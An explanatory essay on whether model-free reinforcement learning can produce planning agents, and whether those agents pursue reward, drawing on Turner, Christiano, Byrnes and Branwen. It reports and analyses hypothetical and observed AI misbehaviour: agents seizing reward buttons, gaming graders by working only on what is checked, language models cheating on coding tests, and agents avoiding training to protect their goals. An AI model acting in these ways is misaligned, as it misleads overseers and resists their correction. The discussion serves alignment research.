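# The argument from evolution that learning without a model can produce agents that plan

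## Learning with and without a model, and the systems that learning produces

The argument from evolution is the claim that a learning process with no model of the world and no foresight can still produce agents that model the world and make plans. Natural selection is the main example. Organisms vary, some variants leave more offspring than others, and the offspring inherit the traits that made the difference. No step in this cycle depends on prediction. A mutation that would help a species survive a drought fifty generations from now gets no advantage today from that future benefit. Yet the cycle produced people, who store grain for the winter and think several moves ahead at chess.

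The example matters in AI safety because some widely used training algorithms also work by trial and error, without forecasting anything. Evolution seems to show that an algorithm that does not plan can still produce systems that do, including systems that plan to obtain what the algorithm rewards. But people also cite evolution for the seemingly opposite conclusion that trained systems may not pursue what training selected them for, since humans do not, on the whole, organise their lives around leaving copies of their genes.

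### The basic terms

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does. The system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does next. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, defines it as a mapping from the history of an interaction to a probability for each possible action. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Reward* is the number the training algorithm uses to update the policy.

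The closest equivalent to reward in biology is *fitness*, an organism's expected contribution of gene copies to later generations. Fitness and reward are both *selection criteria*, quantities that determine which variants or behaviours a process keeps or strengthens. Natural selection and training algorithms are *outer processes*, and the organism or trained network that such a process produces is its *product*. Most of the confusion in this debate comes from attributing to the product something that is true only of the outer process.

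Zhu applies "world model" to any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. In the argument from evolution, the term has to mean something narrower, namely information inside an agent from which one could predict the effects of its actions. A picture of a maze would qualify only when combined with knowledge of what actions do, such as that turning left leads to the left arm. *Planning* means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and evaluating their predicted consequences.

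### A mouse and its cheese

Suppose a mouse runs a maze with a single fork. The cheese has always been in the left arm, and the mouse now turns left on 95 runs out of 100. An experimenter then moves the cheese to the right arm.

Imagine first that the mouse learns without a model, and that all it has learned is one number, *p*, its probability of turning left. Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, discusses a rule for exactly this case. After each run, add to *p* the amount

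α × r × (y − p)

where *r* is 1 if the mouse found cheese and 0 if it did not, *y* is 1 for a left turn and 0 for a right turn, and α sets the speed of learning, say 0.1. The mouse turns left and finds nothing. Since *r* is 0, *p* does not change. It can go on like this night after night. Only when it happens to turn right, about once in twenty runs, does the rule have any effect, and *p* drops from 0.95 to 0.855. Going by the average change per run, the mouse needs about thirty runs to get back to even odds. Some versions of the rule first subtract a running average of recent rewards from *r*, so that disappointment counts too, but the first empty left arm then lowers *p* by only about half a percentage point.

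If the experimenter now carries the mouse to the right arm, lets it see the cheese, and puts it back at the start, *p* does not change. The rule's only inputs are turns and rewards, and the mouse made no turn and earned no reward.

A mouse that learns with a model instead stores three facts: a left turn leads to the left arm, a right turn leads to the right arm, and the cheese is in the left arm. At the fork, it predicts where each turn leads and picks the one that leads to the cheese. Once it has seen the cheese in the right arm, it updates the third fact and turns right on its next run, even though it has never been rewarded for turning right. If nobody shows it the cheese, it also goes left and finds nothing. What it does after that depends on how good its model is. A mouse that knows there is always cheese in exactly one arm can work out from one empty arm that the cheese is in the other.

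In the standard distinction, a *model-based* process or agent predicts the consequences of actions and uses the predictions to choose or to learn. A *model-free* learning process updates from sampled outcomes without predicting how the environment responds to actions. Models take memory and computation, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, defines an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less storage than a full model would, however much data it has processed. In a maze of 100 squares with four possible moves, a table giving the probability of every outcome of every move has 40,000 entries, while a table of action probabilities has 400. The definition works well for tables but is less useful for a large neural network, whose millions of weights could hold a model that nobody built in.

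### The REINFORCE update

The mouse's rule is about the smallest member of a family of algorithms that Williams named REINFORCE. They belong to the *policy gradient* methods, model-free algorithms that make rewarded actions more probable. So does PPO (proximal policy optimization), a later method that also limits how far each update can move the policy. For a policy with weights θ, the average REINFORCE update is

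E[Δθ] = α × E[ R × ∇ log π(a | s; θ) ]

Here *R* is the reward, and π(a | s; θ) is the probability that the policy assigns to action *a* in situation *s*. ∇ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights so that the quantity after it rises fastest. The rule finds the change in weights that would make the chosen action more likely, then scales that change by the reward. E is the average over many trials. Williams proved that with a single fixed learning rate α, the average update is exactly α times the gradient of expected reward, so the updates move the weights, on average, towards higher expected reward without explicitly estimating that gradient.

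The formula has no term for how the environment works. This is easy to see for one turn at one fork, but less so for a long task, where each action changes later situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that one would expect to have to differentiate the environment's unknown transition probabilities as well. This is unnecessary because the probability of a whole sequence of situations and actions is the product of the policy's probability for each action and the environment's probability for each next situation. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. Only the policy's terms contain θ, so the environment's terms have zero derivative, and the learner can estimate what remains from sampled sequences alone.

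Williams suggested that "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms more informatively than "simple", the word he used in his title. He regarded Q-learning, which estimates the future reward to expect from each action in each situation, as learning a local kind of model, whereas it is now called model-free. He did not consider his REINFORCE algorithms model-based even in that local sense.

He also acknowledged its weaknesses. When reward comes only at the end of a long episode, the algorithm spreads credit or blame evenly over everything that happened before, which makes it very slow. And although the average update is in a direction that increases expected reward, a run of luck can make the learner settle permanently on the worse option. If the left arm holds cheese on some nights and the right arm on more, the mouse's rule will sometimes produce a mouse that always goes left. So model-free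 training tends to yield whatever earns the most reward, but it doesn't always do so.

Although the formula has no term for the environment, the environment generates every situation and reward that goes into the average. Over millions of trials, a good deal of information about how the world behaves can therefore reach the weights. The formula does not determine whether the trained system holds this information as a bundle of reflexes or as something that supports prediction.

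### Three meanings of "model-free"

People apply "model-free" to the update rule, to the architecture of the trained system, and to the computation the system performs when it runs. In small examples like the mouse, if one of these is model-free, the others usually are too, which is probably why the term causes so little confusion there.

An update rule uses a model if the learning algorithm predicts the environment's responses, which REINFORCE does not do. An architecture includes a model if its designers built in a part to make such predictions. MuZero, a game-playing system, learns a model of its environment and runs a search algorithm over it before each move. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) observes that the model's location in systems of this kind is known because the designers put it there.

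The computation is harder to identify because nobody chooses it directly. It depends on what the weights have come to do, so identifying it requires examining the trained network. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* cites reports that model-free training produced what look like internal maps of the surroundings in networks with no explicit world model.

A system can be model-free in its update rule and its architecture and still plan. The clearest case so far is in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The network's training was model-free and it had no module for predicting the game, but it had memory and ran three rounds of internal computation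 before every move. Older definitions of planning require an explicit world model, which would have excluded this network, so Bush and colleagues used three other conditions: the agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence what it does. They concluded that the network met all three, partly because when they changed the plans inside it, its behaviour changed to match. That is much stronger evidence of planning than good play alone.

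Conversely, learning with a model may produce a system that does not plan. An engineer can use a model and a lengthy search to find good moves, then train a small network to copy them. The network may only react to its input, even though finding the moves took planning.

A slow outer learning process can also produce a system that learns quickly. Suppose a model-free algorithm trains a network with memory on thousands of mazes in which the cheese keeps moving. The network can learn that it helps to try the other arm after finding one empty, and can then use this habit while its weights stay fixed. Training that produces a system which itself learns is called *meta-learning*. Similarly, natural selection changes the genes of mice over many generations, but a single mouse can learn a maze in its own lifetime. The parallel is imperfect because natural selection also shaped the architecture of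 the brain, while a training algorithm normally works on a network whose layout an engineer has already fixed.

### What the product can do, and what it aims at

Two questions run through the whole debate. Can the product plan? And if it can, what do its plans aim at?

Showing that a system plans does not show what goal it plans toward. Suppose a lamp has hung over the cheese on every night of the mouse's training. A mouse that plans its way to the cheese and a mouse that plans its way to the lamp will take the same route and collect the same reward until someone hangs the lamp in the other arm. The Sokoban network raises the same problem. There is good evidence that it plans where to push the boxes, but in its training boxes on targets and reward arrived together, so we can learn very little from its plans about which of the two, if either, it would favour if they were separated.

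A system is *reward-seeking* if it has a belief about what its grader rewards and acts on it. For example, a network trained to tidy a room is reward-seeking if it works out what the grader checks and does that instead of tidying. A network that tidies because training strengthened tidying is not reward-seeking, however much reward it collects.

Evolution supports the expectation that learning without a model can produce agents that plan, since selection without foresight did produce them. But it also seems to count against the idea that those agents will aim at the criterion they were selected for.

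There are four main views of the example. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that reward shapes an agent's habits of thought without becoming the thing it mainly wants, and cites humans, who were selected for genetic fitness but do not optimise for it. Defenders of the argument from evolution reply that a model-free process can build a model-based agent inside the network, and that this agent may well plan for reward. Others accept that selection tends to produce planners but expect them to have their own goals, which matched the selection criterion in training but may not match it afterwards. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison, arguing that evolution tunes learners who each start afresh and lose most of what they learned when they die, while AI developers train one network directly.

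## The view that reward shapes an agent but is not its goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it collects a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward over doing its task when it can't have both. In his example, such an agent would rather have the reward without the pizza than the pizza without the reward.

The definition concerns only an agent's choices, so a reward optimiser, unlike a reward-seeking agent, does not need an explicit representation of reward. Conversely, a tidying network that pushes everything under the bed because its grader checks only the floor is reward-seeking. Whether it is also a reward optimiser depends on what it would do if it could get the reward with clothes still all over the floor.

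Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning, the kind that trains neural networks, will probably not produce agents that want reward above all else. He expects them to care about it somewhat, as he thinks people do. He rejects the assumption that an agent trained on reward wants reward by definition, which he says he still believed after a doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning.

### What a reward changes

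Turner gives the example of someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, which then has to work out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to it, a step researchers call credit assignment. These might include the thought that it will be fun to see friends, the knowledge that the pizza shop is nearby, and the routine for taking out a wallet. All of them become more likely in similar situations. None is about reward, so strengthening them does not create a desire for reward. If the diner had instead been thinking about how rewarding the pizza was going to be, the same process would have strengthened that thought and made the diner slightly more like someone who eats for the sake of reward.

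Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid the pleasant associations of "reward". Suppose a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot eventually learns that the button triggers the updates, and it considers pressing the button itself. Doing so would only make it more inclined to press buttons. Its training strengthened habits of dealing with trash, and pressing the button puts no trash in the can.

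The human case supports this view less clearly than the pizza story suggests. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would choose the pleasure without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure, unless they were very hungry. That choice looks a lot like the one that defines a reward optimiser. He doubts that pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, but says he does not know how the two are related.

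He also argues that reward is not a utility function, meaning a measure of how good each outcome is. The mouse's rule, α × r × (y − p), gives this some support. Doubling the reward *r* has exactly the same effect as doubling the learning speed α, so a reward of 2 does not inform the mouse that the cheese is twice as good. It just moves *p* twice as far. But suppose the left arm pays r_L and the right arm pays r_R. The average change in *p* per run is then

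α × p × (1 − p) × (r_L − r_R)

The relative size of the two rewards therefore determines which way training tends to push the mouse. A designer who ranks outcomes by reward influences the direction of learning as well as its speed, even if the mouse never comes to care about the ranking.

### Why the convergence theorems do not settle it

Mathematicians have proved that certain algorithms end up with a policy that earns as much reward as possible. This might seem to guarantee reward optimisers, but Turner replies that the theorems depend on conditions that real agents do not meet. His example is value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimate of future reward for every situation and repeatedly recalculates each entry from its neighbours:

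V(s) ← max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ × V(s′) ]

Here *s′* is the situation that action *a* leads to, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Turner imagines an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world. Suppose that life at home gives a reward of 1 a day, the journey takes 100 days and gives no reward, the drug gives a reward of 1,000 once, and γ is 0.99. Staying at home forever is worth 100. If the table starts at zero, the first sweep puts 1,000 in the entry for the drug's location. The second puts 990 in the entry for the place a day's travel away. On the 101st sweep the entry for home rises from about 63 to 366, and the best policy according to the table is now to travel to the drug.

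This happened without anyone trying the drug, because value iteration starts with a full description of the environment. A learner without one has to come across the drug first. Q-learning has a similar guarantee, but only if the learner keeps trying every action in every situation, and Turner points out that a real agent that tried every action would soon kill itself. Policy gradient methods learn only from what the agent does. If an agent seizes its reward button on one run in a billion and trains for a million runs, the chance that it ever seizes the button is about one in a thousand. Until it does, the size of the reward does not affect its weights.

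An agent with some foresight may also avoid such experiences on purpose, as people who care about their families avoid cocaine. Turner concedes that an agent that happened to press the button early in training would learn to press it again, so he advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

### The selection argument

A simpler argument for expecting reward optimisers is that training favours agents that get a lot of reward, so it will eventually produce agents that are trying to get reward.

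Turner accepts that training selects for reward but denies that an agent selected for something must therefore pursue it. Evolution, for example, selected for inclusive genetic fitness, which also counts the gene copies that an organism helps its relatives pass on, but it did not produce organisms that aim at it.

This first use of the evolution example is modest. A single counterexample can refute a rule that is supposed to hold always, but it cannot show that trained agents will not pursue reward. Turner says explicitly that his point would stand even if reinforcement learning did turn out to train reward optimisers. The example also does little to refute the weaker claim that selection usually produces agents that pursue the selection criterion. It does not address whether an agent produced by selection can plan, which other people use the same example to show.

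Turner also has a more direct answer, which is essentially the problem of the lamp over the cheese. Training that favours getting reward equally favours anything that always accompanies reward, such as reaching a goal or heading for the only red object in the room. An agent that wants one of these things scores just as well as an agent that wants reward, so selection does not favour wanting reward over wanting one of them.

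Turner thinks timing will break the tie. An agent will probably come to care about something that went along with reward, such as putting trash away, before it thinks about reward at all. By the time it understands the button, it will also understand that pressing the button would turn it into an agent that no longer puts trash away.

One objection is that an early agent might think "if putting trash away leads to reward, do it", and that training would strengthen this thought. Turner responds by asking why a robot trained in a blue room wouldn't think "if putting trash away leads to the wall being blue, do it". The comparison weakens when the robot trains in many rooms, because it will see walls of other colours, while reward accompanies success in all of them. Turner himself notes that with a broad range of tasks, from solving mazes to writing sonnets, every task could strengthen thoughts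 about reward, while only mazes strengthen an interest in mazes. He replies that training selects equally hard for agents that simply do each rewarded activity. That is true, but an agent with one general motive might be easier to learn than an agent with a separate motive for each task, and we cannot tell from the selection argument alone whether it is.

### Objections from readers

The tie also requires reward to match the task exactly, which it rarely does. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made this point in a comment on the essay. He argued that if a system understands the world well, choosing the actions it expects to lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task. Gradient descent, which adjusts weights in small steps towards better scores, should therefore tend to favour choosing actions that way. Suppose a grader judges each tidied room from the doorway.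 A robot whose goal is tidiness spends as much effort behind the sofa as in front of it. If the robot instead predicts what the grader will see and works on the visible part, it scores slightly higher, even if it has never found a reward button. Christiano agreed that gradient descent does not always find the best policy and that his argument was not a proof, but he thought a better score was a strong reason to expect one policy over another.

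This avoids the problem of exploration, because an agent will constantly encounter small mismatches between reward and task even if it never finds a way to seize its reward signal.

Turner replied that Christiano had explained why a reward-directed policy should appear but not how. In a maze, training has to make "go right" more likely when the exit is on the right, and less likely when a wall is there. The network must therefore learn to distinguish exits from walls. Nothing comparable forces it to represent the number in a computer's memory that records its reward.

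Christiano also asked why, on Turner's account, GPT-3, an early large language model, ever came to process the meanings of words. It did not do so before training, so training had no such processing to strengthen. Turner had described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it, but this objection led him to withdraw that as a general claim about policy gradients in November 2022. The essay now describes reward as making certain kinds of actions more likely in certain kinds of situations. The change weakens the case, since an update that can build new computations could also build thoughts about reward in an agent that had none.

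The exchange also covered an agent that resists its own training. Suppose past training rewarded an agent with 1 for each raspberry, and a maze now contains a blueberry worth 100. Turner argued that an agent able to foresee that the blueberry would turn it into a blueberry-seeker might never enter the maze, and so never be affected by the reward of 100. Another commenter found this combination of abilities bizarre, arguing that an agent that can predict how a reward will change it can also predict the reward, and that any sensible model-based agent would get the blueberry. A third reader pointed out that model-based agents usually choose actions using a learned estimate of how good situations are, which need not match the reward.

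Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's learning algorithms with AI safety in mind, thought the essay should say that an agent "won't necessarily" pursue maximum reward, not that it won't. He argued that reward and task completion go together in the first few situations an agent meets, so it may come to want either or both. If it comes to want the task, and becomes clever enough to see the risk in situations where the two differ, it may avoid them. Christiano answered that this could work only if reward matched the task almost perfectly in practice. Another reader gave the example of a system trained on human ratings, which can nearly always score a little higher by working out what the rater will like. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but noted that training methods often favour one policy over another that scores slightly higher. The arguments on both sides support Byrnes's wording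 better than Turner's.

Byrnes also pointed out that how an agent should protect its goals depends on what the outer process changes. A person who wants to keep caring about raspberries should avoid addictive drugs, because learning within a lifetime changes what that person wants. But if evolution is the outer process, a creature that wants there to be many raspberry-eaters should have as many children as possible, since they will inherit its tastes. Byrnes likened evolution to model-free training that updates at the end of each episode. If he is right, an agent in such training might protect its goals by collecting the blueberry, which is the opposite of what Turner predicted.

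The essay uses humans as an example in two ways, as learners trained by the reward signals in their brains and as products of natural selection. Christiano thought the first comparison was weak because much in the human brain besides reinforcement learning affects what people want. Byrnes disagreed because the code of an artificial reinforcement learner also has many parts. Christiano thought the comparison with natural selection was a much stronger argument for Turner's position, although he thought people do have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren.

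### Reward hacking and the meaning of "reward"

Language models have since become known for "reward hacking", such as writing code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. Many readers took this as evidence against Turner. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target* (2025), he replied that the phrase covers two behaviours. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce output that scores well. In reward optimisation, it tries to raise the reward number for its own sake, for instance by overwriting the function that computes it. He held that nearly everything people had observed was specification gaming, which his earlier essay did not address.

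*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two meanings of "reward hacking". In one, training reinforces undesired behaviour because the reward function scores it highly, and in the other, a model cheats on a task given in a prompt. Either could happen even if reward is not one of the model's goals.

Olli Järviniemi, who reviewed the essay favourably, later withdrew his endorsement and then restored it with a clarification. He still agreed that it is not true by definition that agents optimise reward. But he wished he had made clear that the essay is compatible with reward-seeking behaviour, various forms of which he considered very likely. He counted cheating on coding tests by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, as an example of such behaviour, whereas Turner classed that model's habits as specification gaming.

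In 2022 Turner reasoned that an agent would not know about reward early in training, and so would come to value other things first. In the 2025 follow-up, he acknowledged that language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward for training to strengthen. He now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it "spontaneously". A system would count against this prediction only if, after ordinary training with no instruction to maximise reward, it chose reward without the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. It would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, and do so because of reinforcement learning rather than because it had read that AIs behave this way.

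One reader of the follow-up doubted that anyone expects AI to care about the literal reward number, just as nobody expects evolution to make people spend their days copying their DNA in test tubes. Another found it quite plausible that AI would care about the number, arguing that people do get addicted to drugs and that many who abstain may do so largely because drugs are a poor way of getting reward in the long run.

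### How far the thesis reaches

In the 2022 text of the essay, Turner wrote that he had started with model-free methods but thought the key lessons applied generally. On 18 September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO and REINFORCE. Some critics read this as a concession that the thesis does not cover humans, who often plan with a model. Turner later replied that he had limited only his analysis to the model-free case, and that the lesson applies more widely.

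Turner accepts that some systems optimise reward. One is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses its actions by the total reward it predicts. He says a system optimises reward if most of its optimising power comes from an explicit search for actions that score well on an explicit reward criterion. He does not think this is true of the game-playing system AlphaZero as a whole, but his critics disagree. The 2023 note classifies agents by their training algorithm, but the Sokoban network shows that a model-free algorithm can train a network that plans. If such a network searched for the actions it predicted would earn the most reward, it would be optimising reward by Turner's test.

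## The view that a process without a model can produce an agent that plans for reward

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI and statistics, argues that Turner's thesis fails even for model-free policy gradient methods. Through meta-learning, a network trained with REINFORCE or PPO may come to run its own learning algorithm, which may use a model and aim at reward. Branwen supports this with two examples, natural selection and a gambling problem small enough to work through by hand.

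### The argument and what it can prove

Branwen stated the argument from evolution in a couple of sentences, while answering a forum user who had asked when reward is what an agent optimises. Written out in steps, it goes like this:

1. Natural selection does not plan, model the environment or optimise reward.
2. Natural selection produced human beings.
3. Human beings model their environment and use the model to plan for reward, for instance when they play Go and want to win.
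4. So a process that does not optimise reward can produce a system that does.

The argument from evolution is aimed at the inference from "this algorithm does not optimise reward" to "nothing that this algorithm trains optimises reward". Like the rule that Turner attacked with the same example, the inference is supposed to hold in every case, so one exception refutes it.

For the same reason, the argument does not show how often the exception occurs. Its conclusion would be true whether one trained network in a million planned for reward or all but one did. Natural selection also produced organisms that don't plan, such as moss. Anyone who discusses the question belongs to a species that plans, so our existence is weak evidence of how often selection produces planners.

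Turner's claim was only about what is probable, so a single exception cannot refute it. To refute it, Branwen needs a reason to expect training to produce reward-directed planners fairly often. He argues that a model-free method will tend to find a model-based learning algorithm if the network can run one and the training is varied and long enough to make it worthwhile. He doesn't expect this every time, because the result depends on the network, the data and the amount of computation.

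### The switching bandit

In a bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses between levers, or "arms", that pay out at unknown rates. Branwen took his version from the neuroscientist Matt Botvinick, whose remarks prompted the forum discussion *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*.

Suppose REINFORCE trains a network with no memory and no input. The left arm gives reward, so the network learns to pull left. If the arms swap rewards after training stops, the network keeps pulling left indefinitely, and Branwen agrees that reward is not this network's goal. If training restarts, the network adjusts only slowly, as with the mouse. When the good arm gives reward on 80% of pulls and the bad arm on 20%, the mouse's rule needs about 50 pulls to bring a 95% preference for the wrong arm back to even odds.

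The same kind of algorithm can train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from each step to the next. At each step, the network receives its previous choice and the reward that followed. The arms swap from time to time during training, and then the engineer freezes the weights. After the next swap, the network pulls the wrong arm a few times and then switches, even though its weights no longer change. Branwen explains that its internal state has come to track the odds that a swap has happened.

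How many failures should that take? Keep the payoffs at 80% and 20%, and let the arms swap with a chance of 1% after each pull. Let *b* be the probability, given all results so far, that the current arm is the bad one. A failure is four times as likely on the bad arm as on the good one, so after a failure *b* becomes

b′ = 0.8b / (0.8b + 0.2(1 − b))

Then the arms may swap, which gives

next b = 0.99b′ + 0.01(1 − b′)

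After a win, the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the first formula change places. During a long run of wins, *b* settles at about 1.3% and goes no lower, because a swap could always have just happened. Three failures in a row then have this effect:

| Result | b after the result | b after a possible swap |
|---|---|---|
| Long run of wins | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| First failure | 5.1% | 6.0% |
| Second failure | 20.4% | 21.0% |
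| Third failure | 51.5% | 51.4% |

After the third failure, the other arm is a slightly better bet, so a network that tracked the odds perfectly would switch. In Branwen's illustration, the network switches after five failures, which would be right with these payoffs if the arms swapped about once in 1,600 pulls.

Real mice face almost the same problem in the laboratory. *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models* describes mice that choose between two water ports, which give a reward 80% and 20% of the time and have a 2% chance of swapping after each trial. There too, the third failure makes the other port the better choice. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* describes a version with levers that give a reward 70% and 10% of the time. Trained mice chose the newly better lever more often than chance about four trials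 after a swap. The calculation also shows that a failure is more informative when a good site gives rewards more reliably, as *Inference-Based Decisions in a Hidden State Foraging Task* points out.

Trained networks behave roughly as Branwen describes. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, used a model-free policy gradient method to train a small recurrent network on two-armed bandits whose payoffs jumped during each run of 100 pulls. The payoffs jumped often in some runs and rarely in others, and only the pattern of wins and losses indicated which. With its weights frozen, the network lost less reward than three standard hand-designed methods. It also adjusted faster in runs where the payoffs jumped often, so it had learned something about how changeable the payoffs were.

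Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared such networks with a mathematically optimal player. Their bandits kept the same payoffs for all 20 pulls of an episode, and the trained networks earned almost exactly as much as the optimal player. The researchers also looked for a way to translate between the internal states of the two so that a translated state would lead to the same choice, and they found a good one for most tasks. On the bandits, however, one of their measures was often no better for trained networks than for untrained ones, so the evidence there is stronger for matching behaviour than for matching internal states.

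*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega et al., 2019) gives a theoretical reason to expect this match. It argues that training a network with memory across many tasks directly approximates the average loss over all the situations the network might be in. A network that minimises this average has to make good use of what it observes. The paper concludes that a slow learning system with enough data and computation can learn both a model of its environment and "an entire reasoning procedure". One participant in the discussion of Botvinick's remarks found none of this surprising. He argued that any capable policy responds to what it observes, and that people usually call this adaptation.

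### Inference without look-ahead

The switching bandit shows that a model-free algorithm can produce a fast learner. It is weaker evidence that such an algorithm can produce a planner, because an agent can play this bandit perfectly without planning.

Planning helps when a choice now affects what will be possible or known later. Here it affects neither. The arms swap at the same rate whatever the player does, and both are equally informative, because a win on the left and a failure on the right are equally strong evidence that the left arm is the good one. So the best policy is always to pull the arm that is currently more likely to be good.

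The network doesn't even need the probabilities. Each result multiplies or divides the odds by four, so a single tally that runs from −3 to 3 comes very close to the full calculation. The tally goes up by one when a result favours the left arm and down by one when a result favours the right, but stops at either end. The player pulls left while the tally is positive and right while it is negative. Three failures on the left bring the tally from 3 to 0, where the odds are about even. Comparing the two arms could be called a one-step plan, but a network can instead just check whether the tally is above zero.

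Branwen treats the bandit network's quick switch as a sign of model-based behaviour. He compares it to a person who hears that the cheese has moved and goes straight to the new place, but the network switches only after failing three times. He is right that a network would learn to use an input identifying the rewarded arm if it had that input during training. However, the model-based mouse could use what it had seen without such training.

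Another of Wang and colleagues' bandit tasks has eleven arms. One gives a reward of 5 and nine give 1. The eleventh gives at most 1, but the amount identifies the arm that gives 5. Over five pulls, starting with the eleventh arm earns 20.55 on average, while trying the others one after another earns 11. The trained network started with the eleventh arm and then pulled the best one every time. A fixed routine of pulling the eleventh arm and then the arm its reward identifies would do just as well, because the informative arm was the eleventh in every episode. Training could build this routine in a network that never compares two courses of action, even though the resulting behavior looks like giving up reward now to get more later.

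Wang and colleagues also used the two-step task, which neuroscientists designed to distinguish planning from habit. In a simple version, a player chooses between two buttons that lead to two rooms. Button A leads to the first room on 75% of presses and to the second on the rest, and button B does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%. Suppose a player presses B, lands in the first room and gets a reward. A player who repeats whatever was rewarded will press B again, while one who considers where the buttons lead will press A, because A usually leads to the first room. The network's choices fitted the second pattern.

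A habit can also produce this pattern. A player might have learned "if the first room gave a reward last time, press A" without predicting anything. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed in simulations that model-free strategies can look like model-based ones in this task, and Wang and colleagues suspected that their network worked this way. The original task is also a poor test of planning, since Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, found that planning earns no more reward in it than habit does. Wang and colleagues therefore used a variant that makes planning more useful. A stricter version, in *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* (2021), occasionally reverses which button leads where. This breaks any fixed link between rooms and buttons, but a player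 who plans can update the model and keep planning.

None of this shows that model-free training cannot produce planning. The Sokoban network is much better evidence that it can.

### What "reward" refers to

The third step of the argument is that human beings plan for reward, but "reward" has at least three meanings. It can mean the selection criterion, a signal that the resulting agent receives while running, or the goal that the agent's plans serve.

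| Meaning of "reward" | Recurrent network on the bandit | Person playing Go |
|---|---|---|
| Selection criterion | The number the algorithm uses to update the weights | Fitness |
| Signal received while running | The same number, supplied as an input | The brain's own reward signals |
| Goal of the plans | Pulling the arm that pays, if it has a goal at all | Winning the game |

In the bandit, the first two meanings coincide by design. Wang and colleagues sent the same reward to the training algorithm and to the network's input. Duan, Schulman and Chen (2016), in *RL²*, also gave their recurrent network its rewards as an input, along with its observations and actions. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input, their network did no better than chance on their bandits, because it could no longer find out which arm was giving rewards.

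Animals have no such input for fitness, though they can taste sugar and feel pain, which were both correlated with fitness in the past. Branwen makes this point himself in his essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. The human brain, he writes, plans for objectives that may relate only indirectly to fitness decades away, and people can never observe some of the events that matter for their fitness, such as what becomes of their descendants. The essay describes evolution as a slow outer process with an accurate criterion, which shapes fast inner learners whose criteria may be wrong. It also quotes the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who regarded organisms as "adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers".

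Branwen also thinks the outer process does not always prevail. He notes that natural selection cannot change a person's brain during their life, and that it works so slowly that people may alter themselves, or the whole process, before it has any effect.

Winning at Go is a goal in the third sense. A person can adopt it and drop it within a day, or try to lose instead to let a child win. This goal differs from fitness, the selection criterion, and people who play Go all day may well have fewer children as a result. So the third step of the argument is true if "reward" means a goal that someone has adopted, but mostly false if it means the selection criterion.

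The brain's own reward signals, the second sense, are a harder case. A commenter who had researched dopamine, a chemical involved in those signals, thought that humans optimise for reward, but badly, and that more rational people do it better. Another replied that many very capable people choose against their own reward when something they care about is at stake. Neither could point to an experiment that settles the matter. But even if the first commenter is right, people would be pursuing a signal that evolution gave them, and that signal can differ greatly from fitness, as in drug addiction.

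Evolution is therefore strong evidence that a process without a model can produce planners, but much weaker evidence that those planners will aim at what the process selects for. Turner can accept the first point without giving up his thesis.

The bandit does better on the second, because its network responds to the number that trained it. In a thin sense it even seeks reward, since it tracks which actions are rewarded and chooses accordingly. But Turner's test for a reward optimiser offers a choice between the pizza and the reward, and a bandit can't be given that choice because it has no task apart from getting reward.

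The network also tracks reward only because reward is the best evidence it has of which arm is good. Branwen points out that if it had an input showing the good arm, it would use that and switch without a single failure. If a lamp hung over the good arm throughout training, the network's history of wins and failures would add no useful information, and training would not favor networks that kept a tally. If someone later moved the lamp to the bad arm, the network would probably follow it and keep pulling that arm, whatever its reward input showed. The lamp is the only change to the training setup, and the algorithm and the reward are the same as before.

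### Turning plans into habits

Branwen holds that the reverse case, in which a simple network learns to copy a planner, is often useful because planning takes a lot of computation. A one-line rule about recent failures could replace the recurrent network that solves the bandit. He calls this amortised computation, meaning that the computationally heavy reasoning happens once, during training, and the network applies the result afterwards.

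He sees a biological version in the Baldwin effect, named after the psychologist James Mark Baldwin. When every generation has to learn a behaviour that helps it survive, selection favours animals that learn it a little faster or are born with part of it. After many generations, the behaviour may become an instinct. This doesn't require anything a parent learned to pass into its genes.

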